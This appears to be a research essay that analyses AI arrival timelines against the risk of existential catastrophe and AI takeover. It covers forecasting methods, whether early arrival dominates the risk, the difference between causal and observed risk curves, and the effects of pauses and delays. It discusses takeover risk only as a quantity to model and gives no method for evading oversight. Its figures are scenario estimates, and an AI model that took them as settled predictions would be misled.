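People will keep asking for single numbers. Gneiting (2009) argues in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that forecasts should be probabilistic, but accepts that people often need a single figure for decisions, markets, reporting rules and communication. One EA Forum reader of the Forethought essay said that explaining a distribution to most friends would take an hour.

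A concrete date also makes a scenario easier to follow and criticize. In the same discussion, an *AI 2027* co-author said that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, and that it moved to 2028 when the draft was nearly finished and rewriting would have been a lot of work. Another commenter compared the scenario to a project plan whose steps might add up to four months, although the planner expects six because something usually goes wrong. A detailed story in which nothing unexpected happens will tend to end before the median date.

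Giving two or three dates is a compromise between giving a single date and giving the full distribution. Ord suggested telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. Another commenter proposed giving the dates by which the probability of arrival reaches 25%, 50% and 75%, much as American colleges publish the middle range of their students' test scores. One reader thought three numbers would confuse most people more than two.

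Gneiting stresses that a request for a single date should specify which summary of the distribution to report. Otherwise, forecasters with identical distributions may give different dates because one reports the mean, another the median and a third the mode.

Median forecasts have a practical advantage over mean forecasts because they can be scored before AI arrives. To score medians when some events haven't happened yet, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, replace any date after the scoring date with the scoring date itself. If AI has not arrived by 2036, a median of 2033 has an error of three years so far, while medians of 2038 and 2050 both count as correct so far. No similar method works for the mean, because the mean depends on how late the late dates are.

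Scoring forecasters only on events that have already happened is also unfair, because it favors those who predict early dates. Taggart and colleagues simulated 10,000 product failures and scored the forecasters after four months, using only the products that had failed by then. A forecaster who systematically predicted failure too early beat one who had the same information and used it correctly. Comparing AI forecasters only on milestones that AI has already reached would likewise favor people who expect everything to come early.

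## When early arrival accounts for most of the risk

One argument for urgency is that early arrival is unlikely but so dangerous that a "fat tail" of early dates supplies most of the total risk. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) uses the standard definition of a fat tail, which is one whose probability falls toward zero more slowly than exponentially. By this definition, a tail that ends at a finite value is thin. The early tail of an arrival distribution is therefore never fat, because AI can't arrive before today.

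For early dates, "fat" can only mean that the forecast puts more probability close to now than a bell curve with the same median would. Ord's median is 12 years away, and he puts 10% on the first three years. A bell curve with that median, narrow enough to leave only 1% of its probability in the past, would put about 3% on those years. Kokotajlo's forecast, as Ord describes it, has a median four years away and puts 10% on the first year, where a bell curve built the same way would also put about 3%. Both forecasts are fat in this looser sense, but that doesn't determine how much of the risk comes from early dates.

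### The dominance condition

Pick a cutoff date and call any arrival before it early. Let F be the probability of early arrival, c_E the average risk if AI arrives early, and c_L the average risk in all other futures, including those in which AI never arrives. Early arrival contributes F × c_E to the total and everything else contributes (1 − F) × c_L. Early dates therefore supply more than half of the risk only if

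F/(1 − F) × c_E/c_L > 1

If F is 10%, early arrival has to be more than nine times as dangerous as the average of the other futures. The ratio has to exceed 3 if F is 25%, and about 1.9 if F is 35%.

The left side of the condition is also the odds that AI arrived early, given that a catastrophe happened. Under the earlier threshold schedule, the risk is 80% if AI arrives within ten years and 10% if it arrives later, so early arrival is eight times as dangerous as late arrival. If F is 25%, the odds are 1/3 × 8, or about 2.7 to 1, and early arrival accounts for 73% of the risk. Under this schedule, early arrival accounts for most of the risk whenever F is above 1/9, or about 11%.

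The required ratio drops quickly as early arrival becomes more likely. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the estimated probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. ("SWE" stands for software engineering.) That change lowers the required ratio from 5.7 to about 2.4.

If F, the probability of early arrival, is above 50% and the chance of catastrophe is lower for later arrival, early dates account for most of the risk. But early arrival is then more likely than not, rather than a tail outcome. Ord gives Kokotajlo's median arrival date as 2030, so Kokotajlo's F is above 50% for any later cutoff.

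### Shares of the risk before and after 2030

The table gives each window's share of total risk under two sets of arrival weights. The 2022 weights are Lifland's, and the 2026 weights come mostly from Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten forecast. Each set appears with Lifland's own risk schedule and with the median risks from his poll. Since 2025 has passed, the 2026 columns use the risks for 2025–2030 in the first row.

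| Arrival window | 2022 weight | Share, Lifland's risks | Share, median risks | 2026 weight | Share, Lifland's risks | Share, median risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 9% | 10.8% | 13.8% | 35% | 38.7% | 43.5% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 30.5% | 36.8% | 30% | 30.4% | 32.6% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 24.8% | 23.3% | 20% | 18.4% | 15.4% |
| Later (or never) | 38% | 33.9% | 26.1% | 15% | 12.4% | 8.5% |

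Arrival before 2030 accounts for less than half of the risk in all four cases. The probability assigned to it in 2022 was far too low for it to supply more. With the 2026 weights, it would have to be about 1.9 times as dangerous as the average of the other futures to supply half the risk, but it is only 1.2 times as dangerous with Lifland's risks and 1.4 times with the medians. If the later windows kept their relative weights, early arrival would supply half the risk once its probability reached 46% with Lifland's risks, or 41% with the medians.

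Most of the increase in early arrival's share of the risk since 2022 comes from the weights. Switching from the 2022 weights to the 2026 weights adds 28 to 30 percentage points to that share, while switching from Lifland's risks to the much steeper medians adds three to five.

The individual answers to the poll give much the same result. When the 2026 weights are combined with the answers of each of the 37 accounts that covered all four remaining windows, early arrival accounts for between 26% and 63% of the risk, with a median of 44%. The share is more than half for only six accounts, and would be for only one if the probability of early arrival were 25% instead of 35%. How worried a person is makes surprisingly little difference to the share. One account gave a risk of 2% or 3% for every window and another gave 96% for 2025–2030, but arrival before 2030 accounts for 40% of the risk for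 both.

Early arrival can account for most of the risk if the danger falls more steeply with later arrival dates. The Metaculus figures described earlier fall from 50% for arrival before 2030 to 28% for the 2030s and about 15% after that. With the 2026 weights, early arrival then accounts for 56% of the risk. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the danger falls by almost half between the late 2020s and the 2030s, as on Metaculus, or by about an eighth, as in the medians.

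The early share of the risk also depends on what counts as arrival. The 2026 weights are for AI that can do most office work, which may not be able to take over. Ord's forecast for AI that could take over gives about a 15% chance of arrival before 2030, and the early share is then only about a fifth with either Lifland's risks or the medians. Adjusting for futures without AI raises the early share, but the effect is smaller. Even if AI never arrives in any of the "later or never" futures, and the risk in them is zero, the early shares under the 2026 weights rise only to 44% and 48%.

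The 2030 cutoff is arbitrary, and if it is moved a few years later, early arrival accounts for most of the risk. Under the 2026 weights, half of the arrival probability falls before 2035, but half of the total risk comes from arrival before about the end of 2033 on Lifland's schedule, or about the start of 2032 on the medians. Roughly 70–75% of the risk comes from arrival before 2040. It is therefore much easier to defend the claim that most of the risk comes from the next decade and a half than the claim that most of it comes from the next few years.

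### Why an early tail can't swamp the total

An early tail with probability F can add at most F to the total risk of catastrophe, because the chance of catastrophe given early arrival can't exceed 100%. For example, a 10% chance of early arrival adds at most ten percentage points, even if catastrophe is certain in that case.

The ceiling makes it hard for early arrival to account for most of the risk if one also thinks late arrival is very dangerous. If F is 10%, early dates can account for most of the risk only if the average risk in the other futures is below about 11%. If F is 35%, that average has to be below 54%. The average is 51% on Lifland's schedule with the 2026 weights, so even if arrival before 2030 made catastrophe certain, early dates would account for only 51% of the total risk.

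People who think late arrival is nearly safe can more easily accept that early arrival accounts for most of the risk. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if AI arrives early and 1% otherwise, and the probability of early arrival, F, is 10%. The total risk is then only 1.9%, and early arrival accounts for 53% of it.

When losses have no upper limit, a small chance of extreme loss can dominate the expected value, as Weitzman showed for climate change. Researchers have to estimate how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases from limited data with no examples of extreme warming, and this uncertainty fattens the tail of the distribution. The probability of a disaster then shrinks only as a power of its size, while the value of one more unit of consumption to the people living through it grows exponentially, so the expected value of that unit is infinite. Weitzman called this the "dismal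 theorem". Taken literally, it implies that society should give up almost all its income to limit warming, although Weitzman drew the milder lesson that standard cost-benefit analysis can be badly misleading in such cases.

*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) illustrates the problem with two distributions of warming. The chance of warming above 4.5°C is roughly 10% under both, but the chance of more than 20°C is 0.0045% under the thin-tailed distribution and 1.7% under the fat-tailed one. In Pindyck's simple model, an extra unit of consumption is worth (1 + T)² after T degrees of warming. The expected value of that unit is 13 under the thin-tailed distribution and infinite under the fat-tailed one.

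Pindyck objects that an extra unit of consumption can become extremely valuable but not infinitely so. Suppose its value stops rising at 10°C, where consumption in the model has already fallen by 91%. The expected values become 12.6 for the thin tail and 12.8 for the fat one, so the fat tail hardly matters. Weitzman had anticipated this reply. A cap removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on where the cap is, and nobody knows that. Moving it from 10°C to 20°C raises the fat-tailed figure to 20.8, while the thin-tailed one stays at about 13. (Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, though he agreed that the choice of distribution is important.)

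Weitzman accepted one way to avoid this problem, which is to have strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage. The sum for AI has such a limit by definition, so nobody has to guess where to put a cap. Each c(t) is a probability and can't exceed 1, so leaving out a tail with a 1% probability changes R by at most one percentage point.

Treating an existential catastrophe as an unlimited loss makes every percentage point of R matter enormously, but it doesn't change the shares of risk from early and late arrival, because it multiplies both by the same huge number. The shares change only if the value of what humanity would lose depends on the arrival date.

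### The 10% date as a deadline

Early arrival can deserve priority even when it doesn't account for most of the risk. In *AGI x-risk timelines*, a post on the EA Forum, Colbourn (2022) argued that the deadline for solving alignment should be the date by which AGI is 10% likely, not the median, because waiting for the median would gamble an enormous number of lives on AI not coming early. Adapting an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Colbourn argued that people would prepare much harder for a 10% chance of aliens landing within 10–15 years than they are preparing for AI.

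The strongest argument for an early deadline is that a median deadline leaves a 50% chance that AI will arrive before safety researchers finish preparing. On Ord's forecast, the median is 2038, and finishing in 2029 instead would reduce that chance to 10%. The work will still be useful if AI comes decades later.

The benefit of finishing sooner doesn't suddenly drop once the 10% date has passed. Ord puts 40% of the probability on the nine years between 2029 and 2038, so each year saved in that period protects against another four or five percentage points of arrival probability. How early to aim depends on the downsides of hurrying and on whether a rushed solution would work.

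The argument also depends on an estimate of the risk. Colbourn's post proposes asking people in what year they think the chance of AGI will reach 10%, and how likely doom is if AGI arrives that year. It instead cites an existing survey in which people working on AI risk gave a median of 30% for existential risk from AI that doesn't do what its developers or users intended. At that level of risk, a 10% chance of arrival contributes three percentage points to R. Colbourn thought the figure would be higher for arrival within ten years, because the respondents probably had later dates in mind.

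Some readers questioned the date. Colbourn had claimed that people increasingly agreed AGI was at least 10% likely within ten years, partly because Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, thought it was more than 10% likely within 14. One commenter replied that this was a different claim and that one person's estimate isn't a consensus. Colbourn answered that Karnofsky's figure implied perhaps 6% or 7% within ten years, which would call for much the same action. That is reasonable, but it means the 10% threshold is a rule of thumb.

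Colbourn's *AI Risk timelines* (January 2026) repeated the argument with 2026 as the 10% date. The goal had also changed, from solving alignment to securing a global treaty banning superintelligent AI. A deadline set this way should pass without AGI nine times out of ten, and Ord advises people to be wary of statements that would make their concerns look discredited if AI comes late.

### Hedging without betting

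In his Forethought essay, Ord also recommends hedging against early arrival, which means giving short timelines somewhat more effort than their probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for an early arrival. He thinks governments, academics and civil society should hedge much more. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk hedge heavily, and that some may have gone beyond hedging to betting on early arrival.

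The risk shares can help determine how large a hedge should be. If each doubling of the effort aimed at a window removes the same fraction of that window's original risk, the best division of effort matches the risk shares. Under the 2026 weights, arrival before 2030 would get 39–44% of the effort, compared with its 35% probability. That is a modest hedge, whereas putting 90% of the effort there would be a bet on early arrival.

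Ord argues against betting because many valuable projects, such as new research fields, organizations, doctorates and training programs for students, take years to produce results. In 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have joined since. AI governance was hardly a field ten years ago and now has hundreds of practitioners. These examples were chosen in hindsight, and many new organizations achieve little, so the examples show what long projects can achieve but not what they achieve on average.

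He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it would still be their best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. The main reason is that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best, which outweighs a 20% chance of finishing too late. He also accepts that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and that for some people this is a stronger reason to start work immediately than the chance of finishing too late.

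Long timelines also call for different plans. By 2035 the leading companies, the technology and the American government might all have changed, and China might have caught up in chips. Ord therefore advises people planning for later dates to rely less on the details of today's politics and to consider policies that would fail now.

### Where effort pays

A window's share of the risk doesn't show how much of that risk an extra year of work or million dollars would remove. Under the threshold schedule with F at 25%, early arrival accounts for 73% of the risk. But lowering the risk given early arrival by one percentage point reduces the total by only 0.25 points, while lowering the risk given late arrival by one point reduces it by 0.75. Targeting early arrival is better only if the same effort would lower its risk by more than three times as many points as it would lower the risk given late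 arrival.

Forethought's research note on short timelines calls the expected impact of effort, given a particular arrival date, its "leverage". For work against AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future if there is no takeover. Someone deciding when to spend resources should also multiply by the probability of the date, so the full comparison is

benefit = f(t) × Δc(t) × V(t)

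where Δc(t) is the reduction in risk and V(t) is the value of the future without a takeover. People who argue that short timelines have the highest leverage usually point out that the risk is higher and fewer people are working on it. Those points concern Δc(t), and Forethought thinks they neglect V(t).

Two Forethought researchers estimated V(t) by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on the ones above it. They treat a future as valuable mainly if it comes close to the best possible one. Each cell gives the first researcher's estimate, then the second's.

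| Condition for a near-best future, assuming no AI takeover | AI research automated by 2027 | By 2035 | By 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other major catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well on their values and can trade with those who disagree | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
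| Product | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

Forethought concludes that the future is worth 30–50% more if AI arrives in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a sudden takeoff in 2027 could let a few people seize power. It also values arrival in 2035 at 55–90% more than in 2045, mainly because an authoritarian country is more likely to lead by then. The upper figure of that second range seems to contain an arithmetic error. The first researcher's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the 0.14 given in Forethought's note, which makes the range about 60–75%.

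Leaving aside how likely each date is, lowering takeover risk by one percentage point in a 2035 arrival does as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in a 2027 arrival. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well achieve that larger reduction. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before 2027 without time to train people or build organizations. A later and slower takeoff might also let funders hire large numbers of human-level AI researchers. For work that aims to improve the future if there is no takeover, Forethought tentatively favors focusing on arrival dates around 2045, since humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if AI comes later.

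Adding the 2026 weights makes the two dates closer in value as targets. Here 2027 stands for arrival before 2030, with a weight of 35%, and 2035 stands for the following decade, with a weight of 30%. For the two windows to be equally good targets, the risk reduction in the early window then has to be only 1.1 to 1.3 times as large as in the later one. If the work removes the same fraction of the risk in both windows, the early reduction is 1.09 times as large on Lifland's schedule and 1.15 times as large on the poll's medians. Neither window is clearly the better target on these figures.

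The value estimates are too uncertain to break the tie. Forethought's researchers call several of their inputs "illegible guesses", and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have made 2027 the most valuable date.

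## Whether a later date causes lower risk

c(t) is the risk of catastrophe in futures where AI arrives at date t, whatever the reason for that date. So even if c(t) falls with later arrival, we can't conclude that delaying AI would reduce the risk in a future where it was about to arrive.

Suppose there are only two kinds of world, each with a 50% probability. In one, powerful AI is easy to build and arrives in 2030 with a 60% risk of catastrophe. In the other, it is hard to build and arrives in 2050 with a 20% risk. Within each world, changing the arrival date would not change the risk.

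The risk schedule then falls from 60% in 2030 to 20% in 2050, and the total risk is 40%. If a treaty held AI back until 2050 in the easy world, the total would still be 40%. Out of a thousand futures, the 300 catastrophes in the easy world would happen twenty years later, and the 100 in the hard world would be unaffected. The treaty would raise c(2050) from 20% to 40%, because arrival in 2050 would no longer be a sign that AI was hard to build. A forecaster who relied on the original schedule would wrongly expect the total to fall to 20%, since AI would always arrive in 2050.

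Statisticians call it conditioning when they learn a fact and update on it, and intervening when they change the fact. A falling barometer is evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle back up won't keep the rain away. To write the difference down, let P(w) be the probability of a kind of world w, and let r_w(t) be the risk in that world if AI arrives at t. The observed risk is

c(t) = Σ P(w | arrival at t) r_w(t)

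and the causal risk, k(t), is

k(t) = Σ P(w) r_w(t)

The only difference is in the probabilities used to weight the possible worlds. Someone who learns the arrival date should shift probability toward the worlds in which that date was likely, but someone who imposes the date learns nothing about the world from it and should keep the original probabilities. In the example, k(t) is 40% at every date.

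### Which curve each task needs

In reality, preparation probably reduces the risk somewhat. In the next version of the example, twenty years of preparation removes a fifth of the risk in either world.

| | AI easy to build | AI hard to build |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 50% |
| Arrival without a delay | 2030 | 2050 |
| Risk if AI arrives in 2030 | 60% | 25% |
| Risk if AI arrives in 2050 | 48% | 20% |

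The observed schedule is still 60% and then 20%. Delaying AI until 2050 in the easy world now lowers the total risk from 40% to 34%, a benefit of six percentage points rather than the twenty that the schedule seems to imply.

Calculating total risk still requires the observed curve. The causal curve here is 42.5% for 2030 and 34% for 2050, and weighting those figures by the arrival probabilities gives 38.25%. This is too low because the causal curve doesn't account for AI arriving early in the more dangerous worlds. Calculating risk shares requires the observed curve for the same reason.

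Judging a treaty or a pause requires the causal risks. Even then, k(t) is only a summary, because it imposes the same date on every world, and no treaty can make AI arrive early in a world where it is hard to build. Evaluating a delay requires changing the date only in the worlds where the delay would postpone AI's arrival, as in the 34% calculation.

Published schedules don't always make clear which curve they describe. McAleese asks which arrival date would minimize existential risk, which is a causal question, and says most earlier research tried to predict the date as though it were fixed. Bostrom's curve is also causal, since it gives the risk after a chosen wait. Using either curve in the sum for total risk assumes that the arrival date provides no other evidence about how dangerous AI is.

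### Why late dates and lower risk go together

The most obvious common cause, which Forethought identified, is the difficulty of building AI. When AI is harder to build, it arrives later and takeoff is slower and safer. A treaty can delay AI without making it harder to build. When the treaty ends, takeoff could be as fast as it would have been without it, or faster.

Good government could be another common cause of later arrival and lower risk. A country that takes the danger seriously might both slow AI down and insist on careful testing, so a late date would partly be a sign of caution. A delay without the same caution would lower the risk by less.

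Some of Forethought's other reasons to expect lower risk do apply to a deliberate delay. Safety researchers would still have more years to work, and fields such as cybersecurity would still advance. So part of the slope is probably causal, but nobody has measured how much.

The bias can also make delay look harmful when it would lower risk. AI that arrives very late may come from a new approach that lacks the safety advantages of language models. Suppose AI built with current methods would carry a 30% risk if it arrived in 2030 and a 20% risk if it were delayed until 2050. If current methods fail, a more dangerous kind of AI arrives in 2050 with a 40% risk. The observed schedule rises from 30% to 40%, yet delaying AI built with current methods would lower its risk by ten percentage points. This assumes that developers keep using current methods during the delay. The reduction could disappear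 if a pause on large language models pushed researchers toward other approaches.

### "Weird" worlds

A comment on Lifland's 2022 thread, which he posted as elifland, gives another reason for the gap between the two curves. The commenter was probably Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected AGI unusually soon and gave a 50% risk for each of the last two windows. The commenter was surprised that those two answers were so high, having often said that things would probably be fine if Ajeya Cotra's later timelines were right.

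The commenter explained that imagining AGI in 2042 is different from imagining that Cotra is right. For someone who expects AGI soon, a 2042 arrival may mean that progress was slower than expected or that something "weird" happened. The commenter's example is a frightening AI accident in 2025, followed by a successful 15-year ban that lasts until North Korea builds AGI. By then AI would be cheaper to make, more computing power would be unused, and takeoff would be faster. The commenter guessed that such worlds were more dangerous than Cotra's median world, but was very unsure about the risk of late arrival in general.

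In an invented example, a 2042 arrival carries a 35% risk if progress was simply slow and a 60% risk in the weird worlds. A forecaster with short timelines might think a 2042 arrival is 60% likely to be weird, which gives an overall risk of 50%. A forecaster with Cotra's timelines might put that chance at only 10%, which gives 37.5%. The two agree about how dangerous each kind of world is, but their risk schedules differ because they would explain the late date differently.

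This makes it risky to combine one person's timelines with another's risk estimates for each arrival date, even when both use the same definition of AGI. For example, applying Lifland's arrival weights to Kokotajlo's risks combines a forecast in which late dates are ordinary with risk estimates from someone who would find them surprising.

The two also seem to have approached the poll differently. Lifland's written reasons are mostly about what "extending timelines" would do, which is a causal question, while the "weird worlds" comment treats the date as evidence. The poll's medians may therefore mix the two curves. A future poll could separate them by asking for the risk if AI arrives in 2040, and then the risk if AI is about to arrive in 2030 but a treaty delays it until 2040.

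### What the extra years contain

Even a harmless delay may add little useful time if, as Lifland worried, researchers don't have strong AI systems during the extra years. They could learn less from ten more years with weak systems than from one year with a system close to the dangerous threshold.

Bostrom summarizes the strategy he builds on this idea as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For many of the settings he tries, it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, because he expects a burst of safety progress once researchers have the finished system.

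In his basic model, the best wait depends on the speed of safety work, and is longest when progress is slow but still fast enough to justify waiting. If the initial risk is 50% and safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, the best choice is to launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk so little. At 10% a year the best wait is 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19%. At 50% a year the best wait drops to 3.9 years, and at 99% to just under one year.

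These results depend on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people alive now, who will mostly die within decades if nobody develops superintelligence, so each year of waiting is a loss to them. He sets aside the question of which date would minimize existential risk and warns that the best date overall depends on factors he leaves out.

For existential risk, Bostrom describes a simpler model by Binder (2021), in which the downside of waiting is the chance that another catastrophe strikes first. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly percentage growth in the probability of a safe launch exceeds the background hazard, which is the yearly chance of such a catastrophe. Suppose the AI risk starts at 50% and falls at 5% a year. With the background hazard of about 0.09% a year derived earlier from Ord's estimates, the best wait is 67 years, by which time the AI risk is below 2%. With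 a hazard of 1% a year, the best wait is 22 years, and the remaining AI risk is about 17%.

The years just before superintelligence may well be more dangerous than Ord's average. Forethought suggests that early AI could raise the annual risk of engineered pandemics until better defenses exist, and that war between great powers may be especially likely in the same period. A long delay at this intermediate level of AI would expose the world to both risks for longer. But Forethought weakly expects the wider spread of AI before takeoff to be good on balance, since it could also improve government decisions and defenses against pandemics.

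The weak point of Bostrom's strategy is the pause at the end. A company that races to AGI can pause safely only while its lead lasts, and the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so racing could leave too little time for the pause. The pause would also come when the system was most valuable, and therefore most tempting to deploy or steal.

### Pauses that backfire

Bostrom warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good. A pause might shift the work to less careful developers or let cheap hardware accumulate, and the North Korean scenario involves both.

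Suppose that a two-year pause would lower the risk from 50% to 40.5% if it went well, but would raise it to 70% if it let a careless developer take the lead. The pause then increases total risk if the chance of losing the lead is above about 32%. The break-even point is lower for a less effective pause: if it lowered the risk only to 48%, a chance of about 9% would cancel the benefit.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow the American companies so closely. They learn from American models, methods and published research, so a slowdown in the United States would slow them too. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or automated research to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If American companies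 only withheld finished models, the lead might even grow.

That is a good argument against assuming that China would continue at its present speed. It applies better to a modest slowdown than to a long one, since Chinese developers would eventually catch up and have nobody to follow. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. The project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. This nearly reverses Bostrom's order, in which the pause comes last.

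### Anthropic's six-week delay

A recent decision by Anthropic shows that delaying one step in AI development can be very different from delaying AI's arrival. In November 2026 the company postponed pretraining, the main first stage of training, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei explaining that the delay would last at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the learned numbers that anyone would need to copy the model). He said no incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

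The AI Futures Project modeled how the six-week delay would affect arrival dates. Its December response, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research and development continues. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

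Even if the whole slope of Lifland's 2022 poll were causal, at about 1.3 percentage points a year, a delay of two or three days would lower total risk by only 0.01 points. But the date is a poor measure of this decision, because Anthropic wanted a safer model, and better alignment or security would reduce the risk even if dangerous AI arrived on the same day. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, adds that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. How much these efforts help depends on the work itself and on whether Anthropic's model turns out to be the one that matters.

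Amodei has also proposed a rule aimed more directly at the pace of progress. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout takeoff, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four.

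Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock contrast this with Amodei's statement in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

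At 1.3 points a year, 126 days would lower total risk by less than half a point. The benefit could be much larger if those days fell during takeoff, when researchers had strong systems to study. If safety work then removed half of the remaining risk in a year, 126 days would lower a 50% risk to about 39%. A slope estimated across decades can't show which estimate is more accurate, because it averages over years with very different opportunities for research.

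Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how long those opportunities need to last. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He wants to slow down but opposes a full pause. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project don't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI's help. If they are right, the causal curve may stay high for several years before it falls far, and a short delay would end while the risk was still high.

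## How news about timelines changes the total

A six-week delay at one company barely moves the arrival distribution, but one report in November 2026 moved some forecasters' dates by years. Suppose first that such news changes only the dates, and that the risk for each date stays the same. If the news moves a probability δ from date a to date b, total risk changes by

ΔR = δ(c(b) − c(a))

In the three-date example, the risk is 40% if AI arrives in 2030 and 20% if it arrives in 2035, so moving ten percentage points of probability from 2035 to 2030 adds two percentage points to the total risk.

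Real revisions usually change the whole distribution at once, and cumulative probabilities make them easier to follow. Wherever the risk steps down from one window to the next, the total changes by the size of that step times the increase in the probability that AI arrives before it. If arrival has become more likely by every date, and the risk never rises with later arrival, none of these terms can be negative, so the total can't fall. ("Never" counts as the last step, down to a risk of zero.)

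### From the 2022 weights to the 2026 weights

The table applies this rule to the change from Lifland's 2022 weights to the 2026 weights. Steps and effects are in percentage points.

| Arrival before | 2022 weights | 2026 weights | Step in Lifland's risks | Effect | Step in median risks | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 9% | 35% | 5 | +1.30 | 9.5 | +2.47 |
| 2040 | 37% | 65% | 5 | +1.40 | 19 | +5.32 |
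| 2060 | 62% | 85% | 5 | +1.15 | 12 | +2.76 |

The effects add up to 3.85 points with Lifland's risks and 10.55 with the poll's medians. Lifland had put 1% on arrival before 2025, the most dangerous window, which has now passed. Correcting for this reduces the increases to 3.8 and 10.4 points. Lifland's total rises from 50.45% to about 54.3%, and the total for the medians rises from 49.45% to about 59.9%.

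The same news therefore moves one total by 4 points and the other by 10, although the two were only a point apart in 2022. With the median risks, the higher chance of arrival before 2040 raises the total about twice as much as the higher chance before 2030, because the medians fall most steeply between the 2030s and the following window. The total under the lower Metaculus schedule also rises sharply, from 22% to about 31%.

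For people who think the risk is low, the total changes by fewer percentage points, though the proportional change can be larger. With Kokotajlo's answers to the poll, the total rises from 61% to 72%, an increase of 11 points, or about 18% of the original figure. With those of Katja Grace, another AI researcher, it rises from 7.7% to 9.7%, an increase of two points, or about 26% of the original figure.

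The contribution from the next few years grows much faster than the total. With Lifland's risk estimates, arrival before 2030 contributed 5.5 points in 2022 and contributes 21 with the 2026 weights. Most of the increase replaces risk that Lifland had assigned to later dates. The total has risen by less than a tenth, so someone who hears only that the danger before 2030 has nearly quadrupled may overestimate the change in overall danger.

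The two sets of weights come from different people, so part of the change reflects disagreement between Lifland and Alexander. For the comparison to be fair, "never" must also be handled the same way in both sets. If the last 15% of the 2026 weights were all "never", with no risk, Lifland's total would be 47.5%, and the move to earlier dates would appear to have reduced the risk. Putting ten points on "never" in both years lowers both totals equally and leaves the 3.8-point increase unchanged.

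### Kinds of timeline news

Two pieces of news can sound equally important but have very different effects on the total. The table starts from the 2026 weights and shows the effect of moving ten percentage points in four different ways, then the effect of reaching 2030 without AI.

| News | Change with Lifland's risks | Change with median risks |
|---|---|---|
| Everything sooner: ten points move from each window to the one before | +1.5 | +4.1 |
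| More early arrival, same median: ten points move from 2030–2034 to before 2030 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Shorter late tail: ten points move from after 2060 to 2040–2060 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| "Never" less likely: ten points move from "never" to 2040–2060 | +5.0 | +4.6 |
| No arrival before 2030 | −3.1 | −7.9 |

News that AI is more likely to arrive at all raises the total most, because it replaces a risk of zero with a risk of about 50%. A breakthrough that persuaded a skeptic that AI was possible in principle could matter more than one that persuaded an enthusiast to expect it five years sooner.

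The second row depends most on the shape of the schedule. The change in that row is small here because both schedules decline gradually. Under the earlier threshold schedule, moving ten percentage points of probability across the ten-year mark would add seven points to the total.

For a period that passes without arrival, the new total is

R′ = (R − f₁c₁) / (1 − f₁)

where f₁ is the probability that AI would have arrived in that period and c₁ is the risk if it had. The total falls only if c₁ was higher than R, in other words if the period was more dangerous than average. In the three-date example, reaching 2031 without AI lowers the total from 19% to 10%, partly because the chance of "never" grows from 20% to about 29%.

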